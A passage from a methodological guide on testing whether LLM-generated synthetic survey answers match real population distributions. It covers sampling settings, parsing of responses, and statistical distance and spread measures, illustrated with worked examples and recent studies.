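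Letting the model reason before answering didn't consistently improve the match to real distributions, and it took far more computing time. Anyone who plans to use reasoning in the final study should still test with it on, since it can change the values considerably. With reasoning disabled, Qwen3 answered 42 every time Gu and colleagues asked it for a random number from 1 to 100.

### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

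Zhou and colleagues showed early on, using GPT-3.5, that a model can state a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. They drew 30 samples of 200 people each. The gender split and average age were about right, but 38% of the people lived in rural areas, compared with 20% of the real population. They also reported too few people at both ends of the income range, but that result needs rechecking because their reference percentages for income add up to only 78.5%.

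Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, measured the gap across five models. The task was to reproduce how groups such as Democrats or women answered survey questions. The models either stated the percentages or wrote a list of 30 answers, and for some models the team could also read the token probabilities. The error measure was total variation, the share of answers that would have to change category to match the real distribution. (In example A it is 0.47.)

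Claude 3 Opus had an error of 0.226 when it stated the percentages and 0.325 when it wrote a list, which is 44% higher. Across the five models, the increase ranged from 9% to 44%. Part of the increase comes from the lists being short, since even 30 perfectly random draws would have an error of 0.115. Token probabilities did even worse. GPT-4's had an error of 0.550, compared with 0.363 for giving every option the same share. Meister and colleagues recommend asking for the percentages and using other software to make the random draws.

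Later work broadly supports this. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compares simulated answers with stated distributions on nine tasks and finds that stated distributions tend to be more accurate. Models that did well at one were usually good at the other, but Centaur-70B, which was built to predict human behaviour, ranked second at simulating answers and last at stating distributions. Testing only stated distributions would therefore have ruled out one of the best simulators in the comparison.

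But a stated distribution can also be wrong. Plečko and colleagues tested what models had learned about the US population, using ten datasets on subjects such as income, health, drug use and crime. The 169 tasks covered how an outcome varies with a person's characteristics. A score of 100 meant the model's distribution was statistically indistinguishable from the real one, and 0 meant it was no better than an uninformed guess, such as equal shares for all answers.

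When the models answered as if about one person, the best averaged 22 on tasks with one characteristic and 17 on tasks with two to five. When they stated the probability directly, the best scores rose to 41 and 33. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the other models on a subset of 63 tasks, but still not well. Giving every group the national percentage would have scored 46 on that subset, and Plečko and colleagues note that all the models would score close to zero if measured against this baseline. Web search didn't help on the 11 tasks where GPT-4.1 had scored zero without it. A model can state the national diabetes rate correctly and still be of little use for finding out how diabetes varies with age, weight and income, so the check has to cover the groups the researcher intends to study.

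Model-written code has the same limitation. The computer draws the random values, but from a distribution the model specified. If that distribution has the correct median but too little spread, like the generated incomes in example B, the incomes will be random and almost all different, but rich households will still be far too rare. The whole sample depends on that one distribution, so it helps to request the program several times and see how much the parameters change.

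When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models run code, separate calls kept producing the same values, probably because the software started every run from the same random seed. Telling the models to set the seed from the current time helped, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow the instruction, and calls made at almost the same moment could still produce biased results. Running one program for the whole sample avoids this. A researcher who wants to test the model's own sampling should turn off code execution and record that it was off.

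### A protocol for drawing the sample

The first step is to record the exact model version and the date, since a general name such as "GPT-4o" can refer to different versions over time. The record should also include the full prompt, with any hidden instructions, and whether the model could reason, run code or search the web. For each call, it should include both the raw response and the value extracted from it.

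The sampling record should also include the *temperature*, because it can remove rare answers by itself. Temperature controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens. A temperature of T replaces each probability p with p^(1/T), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a single token decides between "employed" at 95% and "unemployed" at 5%. At T = 1, these shares stay the same. At T = 0.5, the unemployed share falls to 0.05²/(0.95² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.3%, and at T = 0 it disappears. A related setting, *top-p*, keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a given probability. A top-p of 0.9 would remove every "unemployed" answer even at T = 1.

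For example, American Indians and people of more than one race were missing from Zhou and colleagues' samples at temperatures of 0 and 0.5 but present at 1. A temperature of 1 with a top-p of 1 is therefore a sensible starting point, unless the final study will use other settings. Raising the temperature does not reliably widen a narrow range of values, and it can garble the output. At a temperature of 1.2, GPT-4o returned unreadable batches for three distributions in all five of Zhao and colleagues' attempts.

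The next step is *parsing*, or extracting the value from the text. A program that takes the first number it finds will read "As a 45-year-old nurse, I earn 62,000" as an income of 45. An answer of "about 5,000 a month" needs converting, and "between 50,000 and 60,000" needs a rule decided in advance. Each response should go into one of three groups: valid answers, refusals (including "don't know") and unreadable text. Checking a hundred responses by hand will show whether the program sorts them correctly. Refusals should be counted and not retried, while unreadable text may require a better parser or another call to the model.

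Forcing the model to choose from a list prevents unreadable answers, but makes refusal impossible unless the list includes that option. For batches, the record should include both the number of values requested and the number returned. Cutting a long list or topping up a short one changes the sample, especially since the first values tend to be unusual.

The wording needs varying as well. Gu and colleagues asked a model to choose at random from left, right, up, down and fire, and it favoured "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, it favoured "left" and "right". Ahnert and colleagues tested each question with the options written out or labelled by letters, and in the original or reversed order. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the largest models scored 0.74 across these versions when restricted to valid options, and 0.27 when the researchers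 read the first-token probabilities. Comparing results from three or four wordings will show whether a finding depends on the phrasing.

Zhou and colleagues chose the prompts and settings that came closest to the real data, so their results probably overstate how well the model matches those data. It is fairer to choose the wording on one part of the reference data and run the final test on another.

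The number of calls should depend on the rarest case that matters. In example B, 2.2% of households earn more than 300,000, so 1,000 realistic draws would contain about 22. That is enough to notice if they were all missing, but too few to study their incomes in detail. Small groups require far more calls. If young rural women make up 4% of the profiles and 5% of them are unemployed, 1,000 profiles will include only about two who are unemployed. To expect 50, the researcher needs 25,000 profiles, or 1,000 profiles of young rural women alone, weighted back to 4% in the full sample.

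## Comparing whole distributions

Many studies compare only the averages of synthetic and real answers. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reviewed 52 empirical papers that favour using language models in place of people, and 35 of them tested only averages or group percentages. Comparing averages reveals no problem in example A, because both means are 6.79. A t-test, the standard test for a difference between two means, gives a difference of zero at any sample size.

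There are many ways to compare the two distributions as a whole instead. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) uses several statistics together with plots, because no single statistic captures the location, spread and shape of a distribution. Different statistics can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same data, so it matters what each one measures.

### Two plots

The first plot to make shows the cumulative distributions of both datasets on the same axes. The running totals for example A are as follows.

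| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real (%) | 3 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 26 | 38 | 57 | 79 | 90 | 100 |
| Generated (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 33 | 83 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gap (points) | 3 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 21 | 5 | −26 | −21 | −10 | 0 |

The generated curve is too steep. It lies below the real one up to a score of 6 and above it from 7 onwards, which is typical of a narrow range. If a model instead rated everyone a point too happy, its curve would have the right steepness but sit too far to the right. A missing lower tail keeps the curve at zero where the real one has already begun to rise, and an overused answer makes one tall step.

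*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) plots an extreme case. Bielik-11B, a Polish model, was asked 100 times how important God is, on a scale from 1 to 10, to an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. The model answered 5 in 90% of the calls, while 37% of the real men with that profile answered 10. The model's curve is almost a single vertical step, while the curve for the real men climbs across the whole scale.

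The second plot, called a quantile–quantile plot, pairs each quantile of the real data with the same quantile of the generated data. If the distributions match, the points lie on the diagonal. In example A, the 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90% quantiles are 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 in the real data and 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 in the generated data, so the points follow a line flatter than the diagonal.

This plot is more useful for incomes. In example B, with both axes on a logarithmic scale, the points form a straight line through 60,000 with a slope of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A straight line means that shifting and stretching the generated values on this scale would correct them, whereas a bend indicates some other error. The plot also shows the richest households more clearly than a cumulative plot, where the top 1% occupy only the top 1% of the height.

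### The largest gap between the curves

The KS (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) distance is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of real values at or below x and G(x) is the share of generated values at or below x. In example A, D is 0.26, at a score of 7.

The KS test compares D with the gaps that two random samples from one population would produce. With n real and m generated values, it rejects at the usual 5% level when D is above about

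1.36 × √((n + m)/(n × m)).

With 50 values in each sample, this threshold is 0.27, so the KS test does not reject, even though nobody in the generated data scores below 5 or above 8. With 1,000 values in each, the threshold drops to 0.061 and the test rejects. A non-significant KS test on a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the generated data match the real distribution.

Ties make the problem worse. The formula assumes continuous values, with no two the same, but a scale from 1 to 10 allows only ten values. The curves can then differ at only nine points, which leaves fewer chances for a large random gap, so the usual threshold is too high. The solution is to pool the 100 values, split them at random into two sets of 50, compute D, and repeat this several thousand times. In example A, the usual formula gives a 7% probability of a gap this large arising by chance, while reshuffling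 gives about 2%, which changes the result from not significant to significant.

The KS distance is also a poor measure of narrowness. When a distribution is too narrow but has the right centre, the error splits into one gap below the middle and another above it, here 0.21 and 0.26, and the KS distance includes only the larger. A variant, Kuiper's test, adds the two, giving 0.47.

*UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on the KS test, shows how the test depends on sample size. It contains 448 problems that each describe a known random process, such as how many of six components fail an inspection. A model answers each problem 100 times in separate calls, and the benchmark compares its answers with 10,000 draws from the true process. The model fails only if a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. This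 rule is lenient because, by the usual formula, D has to exceed about 0.22 at these sample sizes before the model fails. Ties make failing even harder on problems with few possible answers.

Even so, the best of the 20 models, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Super, passed only 32.6% of the problems. GPT-5.4 passed 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 4.7%. With two answers per problem instead of 100, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have passed 97.8%, because almost any two plausible values are compatible with the true process. In these tests, the models gave one value per call. When Abaskohi and colleagues asked for lists of ten values instead, Nemotron's pass rate on the text and code problems rose from 35% to 52%. Models also did better with batches in the dice study. Both that study and this benchmark test only how well a model draws values.

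### Adding up the gaps

The *Anderson–Darling* statistic uses the gap at every score. It squares the gaps, so that positive and negative ones can't cancel, and gives more weight to those near the ends of the distribution:

A² = (nm/(n + m)) × Σ h(x) × (F(x) − G(x))² / [H(x)(1 − H(x))].

Here h(x) is the share of the two combined samples that falls on x, and H(x) is the running total of those shares. The sum leaves out the highest score, where both curves are at 100%. Dividing by H(x)(1 − H(x)), which is small near either end, gives the tails more weight.

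For example A with 50 values on each side, A² is 6.5, above the 5% threshold of about 2.5, so the Anderson–Darling test rejects data that the KS test in its usual form accepts. It can still miss differences in the tails, because h(x) is small wherever few people score x. Statistics designed for the tails come later.

### Comparing the answers one by one

Chi-square compares the share of each answer separately, without any running totals. If rᵢ is the real share of answer i and gᵢ the generated share, the *chi-square divergence* is

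χ² = Σ (gᵢ − rᵢ)² / rᵢ,

which is 1.12 in example A. The chi-square test for two samples of n values each uses a related quantity, n × Σ (rᵢ − gᵢ)² / (rᵢ + gᵢ). The test becomes unreliable when an answer has an expected count below about five. With 50 values on each side, the checker should therefore merge scores 1 to 5 into one band and 9 to 10 into another. The statistic is then 28, against a 5% threshold of 9.5, so this test rejects as well.

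The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* uses the ratio of the two shares instead of the difference:

KL(real to generated) = Σ rᵢ × log₂(rᵢ / gᵢ).

The result is in bits when the logarithms are base 2. If real people give an answer that the model never gives, the formula divides by zero and the result is infinite. This happens in example A, where 35% of people gave one of six scores that are absent from the generated data. An infinite value shows that an answer is missing, but the result would also be infinite if only one person in ten thousand had given that answer.

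Some researchers give the empty categories a tiny share to make the divergence finite, but the result then depends mostly on the share they choose. In example A, a share of 0.1% gives 2.0 bits and a share of 0.0001% gives 5.4 bits. Reversing the direction also avoids the infinity, because the sum then runs only over answers the model gave. The divergence from generated to real is 0.91 bits, and the missing answers affect it only indirectly. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) warns that switching the order can change the conclusion about whether a model represents people, so a study that reports this divergence should name its direction. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), for example, measures it from human to model answers on a five-point scale.

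The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, M = (real + generated)/2:

JS = ½ KL(real to M) + ½ KL(generated to M).

M is never zero where either distribution has any values, so the result is always finite. Swapping the two distributions doesn't change it. In example A, the result is 0.26 bits.

Published Jensen–Shannon values are hard to compare because papers report them in different units. *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) uses base-2 logarithms, which give a range from 0 to 1. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) mostly uses natural logarithms, which give a maximum of 0.69, and some of its tables report the Jensen–Shannon *distance*, which is the square root of the divergence. For example A, the divergence is 0.26 with base-2 logarithms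 and 0.18 with natural logarithms, and the corresponding distances are 0.51 and 0.43. A reader who found 0.51 in one paper and 0.18 in another could easily conclude that the second model was much better, even though both values can describe the same result.

None of these answer-by-answer measures depends on the order of the answers, so relabelling the scores at random, in the same way for both datasets, would not change the results. That is appropriate for occupations or regions, but it loses information about life satisfaction, where answering 7 instead of 8 is a smaller error than answering 1 instead of 8.

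### How far the answers have to move

The *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance the values have to move to match, takes this into account. On a scale from 1 to 10, it equals the sum of the gaps between the cumulative curves, ignoring their signs:

W₁ = |F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + … + |F(9) − G(9)|.

Adding up the sizes of the gaps in example A gives 3 + 5 + 9 + 14 + 21 + 5 + 26 + 21 + 10 = 114 percentage points, or 1.14 points on the scale. Dividing by 9, the greatest possible distance, gives 0.127. The difference between the means is the sum of the same gaps with their signs included, which is zero here because the positive and negative gaps cancel.

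Suppose a model matched the real column except for the 10% of people who score 10. If it gave them all a 9, the Wasserstein distance would be 0.1 points. If it gave them all a 1, the distance would be 0.9 points. The KS distance would be 0.10 in both cases, because it depends on the order of the answers but not on how far apart they are. The total variation distance would also be 0.10 in both cases. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reports total variation and Wasserstein together for this reason. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses Wasserstein for questions with ordered answers and total variation for questions with unordered ones. It notes that Wasserstein reduces to total variation when all categories are treated as equally far apart.

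Wasserstein assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, so moving from 1 to 2 counts as much as moving from 7 to 8. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) scores its models by one minus the KS distance, but says KS is technically unsuited to rating scales because nobody can measure the distance between two ratings. KS uses only the order of the ratings, though, so the objection applies much more to Wasserstein. Example A scores 0.74 on one minus the KS distance. According to Ahn and colleagues, models in the purchase study scored 0.26 to 0.46 when they gave ratings directly, and converting their written answers into ratings raised the score to as much as 0.92.

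For incomes, the Wasserstein distance is in units of money, and rich households account for most of it. In example B it is about 27,400, of which 22,500 comes from the richer half of households. On log incomes it is 0.32, and both halves contribute equally. The KS distance is 0.16 on both scales. The log version is better for checking data on poor households, because an error of 10,000 matters far more for a poor household than for a rich one.

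*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the normalised Wasserstein distance and the Jensen–Shannon distance with equal weights to produce a single ranking of models. However, the two distances are on very different scales. In example A, the average would combine a normalised Wasserstein distance of 0.127 with a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.43 or 0.51, so the Jensen–Shannon distance would largely determine the result.

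### Subtler faults

Almost any of these measures will detect a fault as large as the one in example A, given enough data. The earlier sections described two smaller changes to the real column. One removed the most dissatisfied people by moving scores of 1 and 2 up to 3 and 4. The other kept the mean, spread and tails but raised the share of 7s to 31%. The table compares all three cases, and the tests use 1,000 values in each of the two samples being compared.

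| | Example A | Most dissatisfied removed | Too many 7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| KS distance (threshold 0.061) | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Anderson–Darling (threshold 2.5) | 129 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Chi-square test (threshold 16.9) | 589 | 62 | 90 |
| Kullback–Leibler, real to generated (bits) | infinite | infinite | 0.15 |
| Jensen–Shannon (bits) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
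| Wasserstein (points) | 1.14 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The KS test misses both smaller faults, the absence of the most dissatisfied people and the excess of 7s, even with 1,000 values in each sample. Removing the most dissatisfied people affects only 5% of the population, so the two cumulative distributions can't differ by more than 0.05 at any point. Anderson–Darling gives the tails extra weight but still misses that fault, and it only just detects the excess of 7s. Chi-square easily detects both faults because it compares each answer's share with the expected share, so two empty categories stand out.

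The distances in the last two rows are small, but judging whether 0.03 bits or 0.10 points is acceptable requires a baseline, which comes with the pass mark.

### When two measures disagree

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026), the security study that had each model imitate a survey of 20 practitioners, found a conflict of this kind in real data. It compared the generated percentages with the practitioners' answers using both Jensen–Shannon and chi-square divergence. The models were close to the humans and to one another by Jensen–Shannon, but most were badly wrong by chi-square, which also ranked them differently.

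Giarimpampa and colleagues explain that the models reproduced the broad pattern of answers but gave too much weight to rare options, which chi-square penalises heavily. The measure divides each squared error by the option's real share, so the same error adds more when that share is small. If 1% of people choose an option and the model says 10%, that option adds 0.09²/0.01 = 0.81 to the divergence. If 10% choose it and the model says 1%, it adds 0.09²/0.10 = 0.081, a tenth as much. Leaving an option out adds only its real share. The chi-square divergence is therefore much more sensitive to overstated rare answers than to missing ones, which are the more common worry with synthetic respondents.

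But part of the contrast comes from how the study converts the measures into similarity scores, using 1 − JS and 1/(1 + χ²). For example A, the scores are 0.74 and 0.47, so the same data look fairly similar by one and poor by the other, even without any effect from rare options. The reference sample was also small. With 20 practitioners, each person's answer accounts for 5 percentage points, and chi-square magnifies that uncertainty for the options that few people chose.

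Measures also disagree in the random-process benchmark. Abaskohi and colleagues describe their KS pass rates as broadly consistent with Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the two measures rank Nemotron and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in opposite orders on problems worded as text. Nemotron passed 40% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5%, yet Nemotron's average divergence was nearly twice as large (0.48 against 0.25). One possible reason is that Jensen–Shannon divergence compares categories, so continuous values must first be binned, and 100 widely scattered values can leave many bins empty. For income, a measure that doesn't need bins is safer.

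### Location, spread and shape

A single distance doesn't show what is wrong. The Wasserstein distance of 1.14 points in example A would be the same if the model had the right spread but placed everyone 1.14 points too high. A version that squares the moves can separate these errors. Line up the real values from lowest to highest, do the same with the generated ones, and pair them off. The average squared difference between the pairs is the squared *Wasserstein-2* distance, and it splits exactly into

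W₂² = (μ_F − μ_G)² + (σ_F − σ_G)² + 2σ_Fσ_G(1 − ρ).

The first term is the error in location, where μ_F and μ_G are the real and generated means. The second is the error in spread, where σ_F and σ_G are the standard deviations. The third is the error in shape, where ρ is the correlation between the paired values. If the generated distribution is a shifted and squeezed copy of the real one, ρ is 1 and the third term is zero.

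In example A, the standard deviations are 2.19 and 0.78.

| Part | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0 | 0% |
| Spread | 1.99 | 89% |
| Shape | 0.25 | 11% |
| Total | 2.24 | 100% |

Nearly all of the error therefore comes from lack of spread. Squaring gives long moves extra weight. The 3% of people who score 1 are matched with generated scores of 5, and those pairs alone contribute 0.48 of the 2.24. In example B, the error on log incomes comes entirely from the spread term, which is 0.4² = 0.16.

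Ahn and colleagues applied this split to four public datasets that contain human answers and model predictions for the same people. The Megastudy and Twin-2K-500 draw on the same pool of participants, and the models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, received long records of each person's earlier answers. SocSci210 covers social science experiments, with predictions from a version of Qwen2.5 that other researchers had trained on answers from different experiments. The last dataset contains Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 predictions for four attitude questions in the ANES election survey. Except for the number of questions, all figures in the first five rows are medians across questions, so the three shares don't add up to 100%.

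| | Megastudy | Twin-2K-500 | SocSci210 | ANES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 133 | 49 | 556 | 4 |
| Generated spread ÷ real spread | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Location share | 17% | 37% | 22% | 40% |
| Spread share | 36% | 26% | 37% | 4% |
| Shape share | 33% | 32% | 29% | 60% |
| Skewness correlation if only shifted and narrowed | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.63 | – |
| Actual skewness correlation | 0.40 | 0.41 | −0.03 | – |

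In the three larger datasets, the models' answers had about half to two thirds of the human spread. The SocSci210 ratio excludes 28 outcomes for which the model gave every person the same answer, so it understates the narrowing. Narrowing accounts for only part of the distance between the model and human distributions, and differences in shape account for about another third. Example A is simpler than most real cases in this respect, but its normalised Wasserstein distance of 0.127 is typical, close to the Megastudy median of 0.131.

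Rounding alone could produce some error in shape, because narrowing a distribution on a short scale forces many different answers onto the same few numbers. To allow for this, Ahn and colleagues took the human answers to each question, shifted and narrowed them to match the model's mean and spread, and rounded them to the original scale. If the models had only shifted and narrowed the answers, the skewness (lopsidedness) of their distributions would have correlated with human skewness at 0.63 to 0.75 across questions. The actual correlations were much lower, and in SocSci210 there was no relationship. Stretching the generated answers to the right spread would therefore not correct their shape.

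On ANES, by contrast, GPT-3's typical spread was almost exactly right, and most of the remaining distance from the real distribution came from the shape. There were only four questions, and GPT-3's answers were too narrow on two of them, so this is not evidence that older models spread their answers better. It does show that a distribution can be wrong even when its spread ratio is near 1.

None of these measures depends on who gave which answer, either, so shuffling the generated answers among the profiles would leave every distance unchanged. Ahn and colleagues therefore tested separately whether the models predicted how far each person's answer lay above or below the average for that question. The squared correlation, which is 100% for perfect predictions, was between 1.8% and 10.8% in the four datasets. Inconsistent human answers explain only part of the low correlations, since 61% of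 the variance in these deviations persisted when Twin-2K-500 participants answered the same questions about four weeks later.

Predicting that each participant would give the other participants' average answer was more accurate than the model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. That prediction has no spread, so measuring accuracy for individuals again favours narrow answers.

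## Measuring whether the values fall in too narrow a range

A distance between two distributions combines errors of every kind, so the checker also needs measures of spread alone. These measures can give different results because some depend heavily on extreme values and others only on the middle of the distribution.

### Measures of spread

The *spread ratio* is the standard deviation of the generated values divided by that of the real values. A ratio of 1 means equal spread, and a ratio below 1 means the generated values lie too close together. In example A it is 0.78/2.19 = 0.36. Papers use several names for this measure, and *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) calls it both a dispersion ratio and a variance ratio. A true ratio of variances is the square of the spread ratio, which would be 0.13 in example A, so it's worth checking the formula before comparing two papers.

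A few extreme values can make a standard deviation misleading. The New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations asks about 1,300 American household heads what inflation they expect over the next year. One answer was 11,200%, according to Rillo (2025), in *Representative Agents in Disguise*. In a sample of 1,300, that answer alone would push the standard deviation to about 310 percentage points, and any model's answers would look far too narrow by comparison. Rillo therefore capped the answers at the 1st and 99th percentiles, which reduced the standard deviation to 11.2 percentage points.

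The *interquartile range*, the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles, avoids this problem because it leaves out the outer half of the data. In the inflation survey it runs from 2% to 7%, with or without the 11,200% answer. In example A it runs from 5 to 8 for real people and from 6 to 7 for the generated data, so the interquartile-range ratio is 1/3 ≈ 0.33. On a short scale, a small change in the answers can make this ratio jump. If 2% of real people had answered 6 instead of 5, the lower quartile would move from 5 to 6 and the ratio would rise to 0.5.

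A related figure is the share of generated values that fall inside the real middle 50%. On a short scale, the real share is usually above 50% because many people give the same answer. In example A, 65% of real people score from 5 to 8, compared with 100% of the generated respondents. A shift in the generated values also changes this share, and can hide the effect of a narrow spread. If the generated incomes in example B kept their narrow spread but had a median of 103,000, almost exactly half of them would fall inside the real middle 50%. The checker should therefore compare the medians too.

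For incomes, the usual measure is the *90/10 ratio*, the 90% quantile divided by the 10% quantile. In example B it is 167,000/21,500 ≈ 7.8 for real households and 100,000/36,000 ≈ 2.8 for generated ones. The ratio doesn't depend on the currency or on whether the incomes are monthly or yearly.

| Example B | Real | Generated | Generated ÷ real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of log income | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
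| Standard deviation of income | 78,200 | 27,100 | 0.35 |
| Interquartile range | 67,900 | 32,800 | 0.48 |
| 90/10 ratio | 7.8 | 2.8 | 0.36 |
| Share inside the real middle 50% | 50% | 82% | – |

The figures in the last column differ even though the data have only one fault. The standard deviation of income depends mostly on the richest households. Dividing one 90/10 ratio by another exaggerates the difference because each is already a ratio. Dividing their logarithms instead gives 0.50, the same as the spread ratio of log income.

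The narrow range also explains why the generated mean in example B is 65,000 instead of about 82,600, although the median is right. Income has a long upper tail, so squeezing the distribution removes more from the top than it adds at the bottom. Raising every generated income by 27% would fix the mean, but it would push the median up to 76,000 and leave the 90/10 ratio at 2.8.

Top-coding can distort the 90/10 ratio. In the real data, 12.6% of households are at or above the earlier threshold of 150,000, so top-coding changes the 90% quantile. Replacing these households' incomes with the threshold would lower the ratio from 7.8 to 7.0, and replacing them with their average would raise it to 11.1. The 80/20 ratio (3.8 for real households and 2.0 for generated ones) isn't affected because both quantiles are below the threshold. The 90/10 ratio isn't meaningful when the 10% quantile is zero or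 negative, as can happen with personal income or expected inflation. The difference between the two quantiles can still be used, and in the inflation survey it is 16 percentage points, from −1% to 15%.

Ruling out a narrow range takes more than one of these measures. An earlier variant of example B moved the real incomes halfway toward 60,000, except those in the poorest and richest tenths. The ratio of the 95% quantile to the 5% quantile would still be 13.9, but the interquartile range would be half as wide.

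### How certain the ratio is

A *bootstrap* interval shows how much a spread ratio could vary by chance. The checker draws a new sample of the same size from the real data, putting each value back after drawing it. The checker then does the same with the generated data, calculates the ratio, and repeats these steps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. In example A, the interval runs from roughly 0.27 to 0.47 with 50 values in each sample and from 0.34 to 0.38 with 1,000. Both intervals are far below 1, so 50 values are enough to reveal a fault of this size, which the KS test in its usual form did not detect.

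The resampling has to match how the data were produced. If a survey interviewed people in clusters, such as villages, the checker should draw whole clusters. If the model generated answers in batches, the checker should draw whole batches. When each synthetic respondent copies a real person's profile, the real and synthetic answers should be drawn as a pair. Powdthavee resampled the World Values Survey by drawing entire countries, each with all its respondents and their generated scores. Treating the respondents as independent would have made the intervals too short, since people in the same country tend to resemble each other.

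The *Brown–Forsythe test* checks whether two samples differ in spread. It replaces each value with its distance from the median of its own sample, then tests whether the average distances differ. In example A, the average distance is 1.69 points for real people and 0.55 points for the generated respondents. With 50 values in each sample, the test statistic is about 27, above the 3.9 needed for significance at the 5% level. The older F test compares the variances directly, but it assumes normally distributed data and gives false alarms when the data has long tails.

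The Brown–Forsythe test suits modest samples of independent, unweighted values. Incomes need converting to logarithms first, because otherwise a population in which everyone earned twice as much would seem to have twice the spread. The bootstrap works better for weighted surveys, batches or matched respondents. The Brown–Forsythe test is also of little use on very large samples, because it detects differences that are usually too small to matter. With 94,000 values in each sample, even a spread ratio of 0.99 would be statistically significant.

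### Why one best guess per profile narrows the data

The earlier example of profiles that explain 15% of the variance showed that even the correct average for every profile gives too little spread. The reason is the *law of total variance*. If Y is the answer and X the profile,

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

The first term is the variance of the average answers across profiles, and the second is the average variance among people who share a profile. Giving everyone with the same profile the best guess for that profile keeps the first term but sets the second to zero.

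Suppose half of the real people in example A are in good health and average 7.64, while the other half are in poor health and average 5.94. Each average is 0.85 from the overall mean, so the variance between the groups is 0.85² = 0.72. The total variance is 4.79, which leaves 4.07 within the groups. A model that returned 7.64 for every healthy person and 5.94 for everyone else would have a standard deviation of 0.85 and a spread ratio of 0.39. Its mean would be exactly right, since the two values average to 6.79.

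More detailed profiles only partly fix the problem. If the profile explains a share R² of the variance, the best possible guesses have a spread ratio of √R², so even a profile that explained half of the variance would give only 0.71. The problem also occurs without language models. Powdthavee also predicted life satisfaction with two ordinary regression methods fitted to real answers from the survey, and those predictions were too narrow as well.

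Real models don't follow this formula exactly, because they can exaggerate the differences between profiles. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 synthetic respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They put 15 attitude questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini and measured how much of the variation in the answers the profiles explained.

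| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the profile, as a share of all human variance | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| The same, as a share of the source's own variance | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

If the models had returned the correct average for each profile, every value in the first row would be 0.19. Instead, the profiles shifted the models' answers two to three times as much as they shifted people's. Asking again with the same profile added little variation, only 12% of the variation that profiles leave unexplained among people. Some of that human variation is noise in how people answer, but the gap remained even when Suchecki and Florès assumed that noise made up half of the human variance.

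Dividing the first row by the second gives each model's approximate total variance relative to people's, which is about 0.89 for Gemini and 0.64 for GPT-5-mini. These correspond to spread ratios of 0.94 and 0.80. Gemini would therefore nearly pass a check of the overall spread, but only because too much variation between profiles makes up for too little within them.

To detect this, the checker can compare the variance between profiles and the variance within profiles separately. For the real data, a regression of the answers on the profile variables splits the variance into an explained part (between profiles) and a remainder (within profiles). For the model, the checker can request perhaps 20 answers for each of 200 profiles and calculate both variances directly.

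Other studies show how much the spread ratio depends on the setup. *SYN-DIGITS* (2026) compares ten ways of building *digital twins*, which are synthetic respondents each based on one real person's earlier answers. Each setup's median spread ratio across questions fell between 0.49 and 0.95, and the highest again came from a Gemini 2.5 model. A median can also hide questions where the answers are too spread out. One GPT-4.1 setup had a median of 0.49, but its answers were not too narrow on about a third of the questions.

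In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the twins' answers had a lower standard deviation than the humans' for 154 of 164 outcomes. That study, *SYN-DIGITS* and two of the datasets in which Ahn and colleagues found ratios near 0.6 all draw on the same pool of about 2,000 Americans, so they are not independent confirmations. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026) reports marketing experiments in which one model's ratios ranged from 0.34 to 0.49, and changing the model, prompt, format or temperature did not restore the human spread.

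### Life satisfaction and income in 66 countries

Powdthavee carried out the largest test of spread in life satisfaction, using 93,901 respondents from 66 countries and territories. Each respondent's profile listed age, sex and country, then answers on work, education, income, hardship, religion, trust and sense of control over life, among other things, but left out life satisfaction and happiness. Six models each returned one whole number from 1 to 10 per profile.

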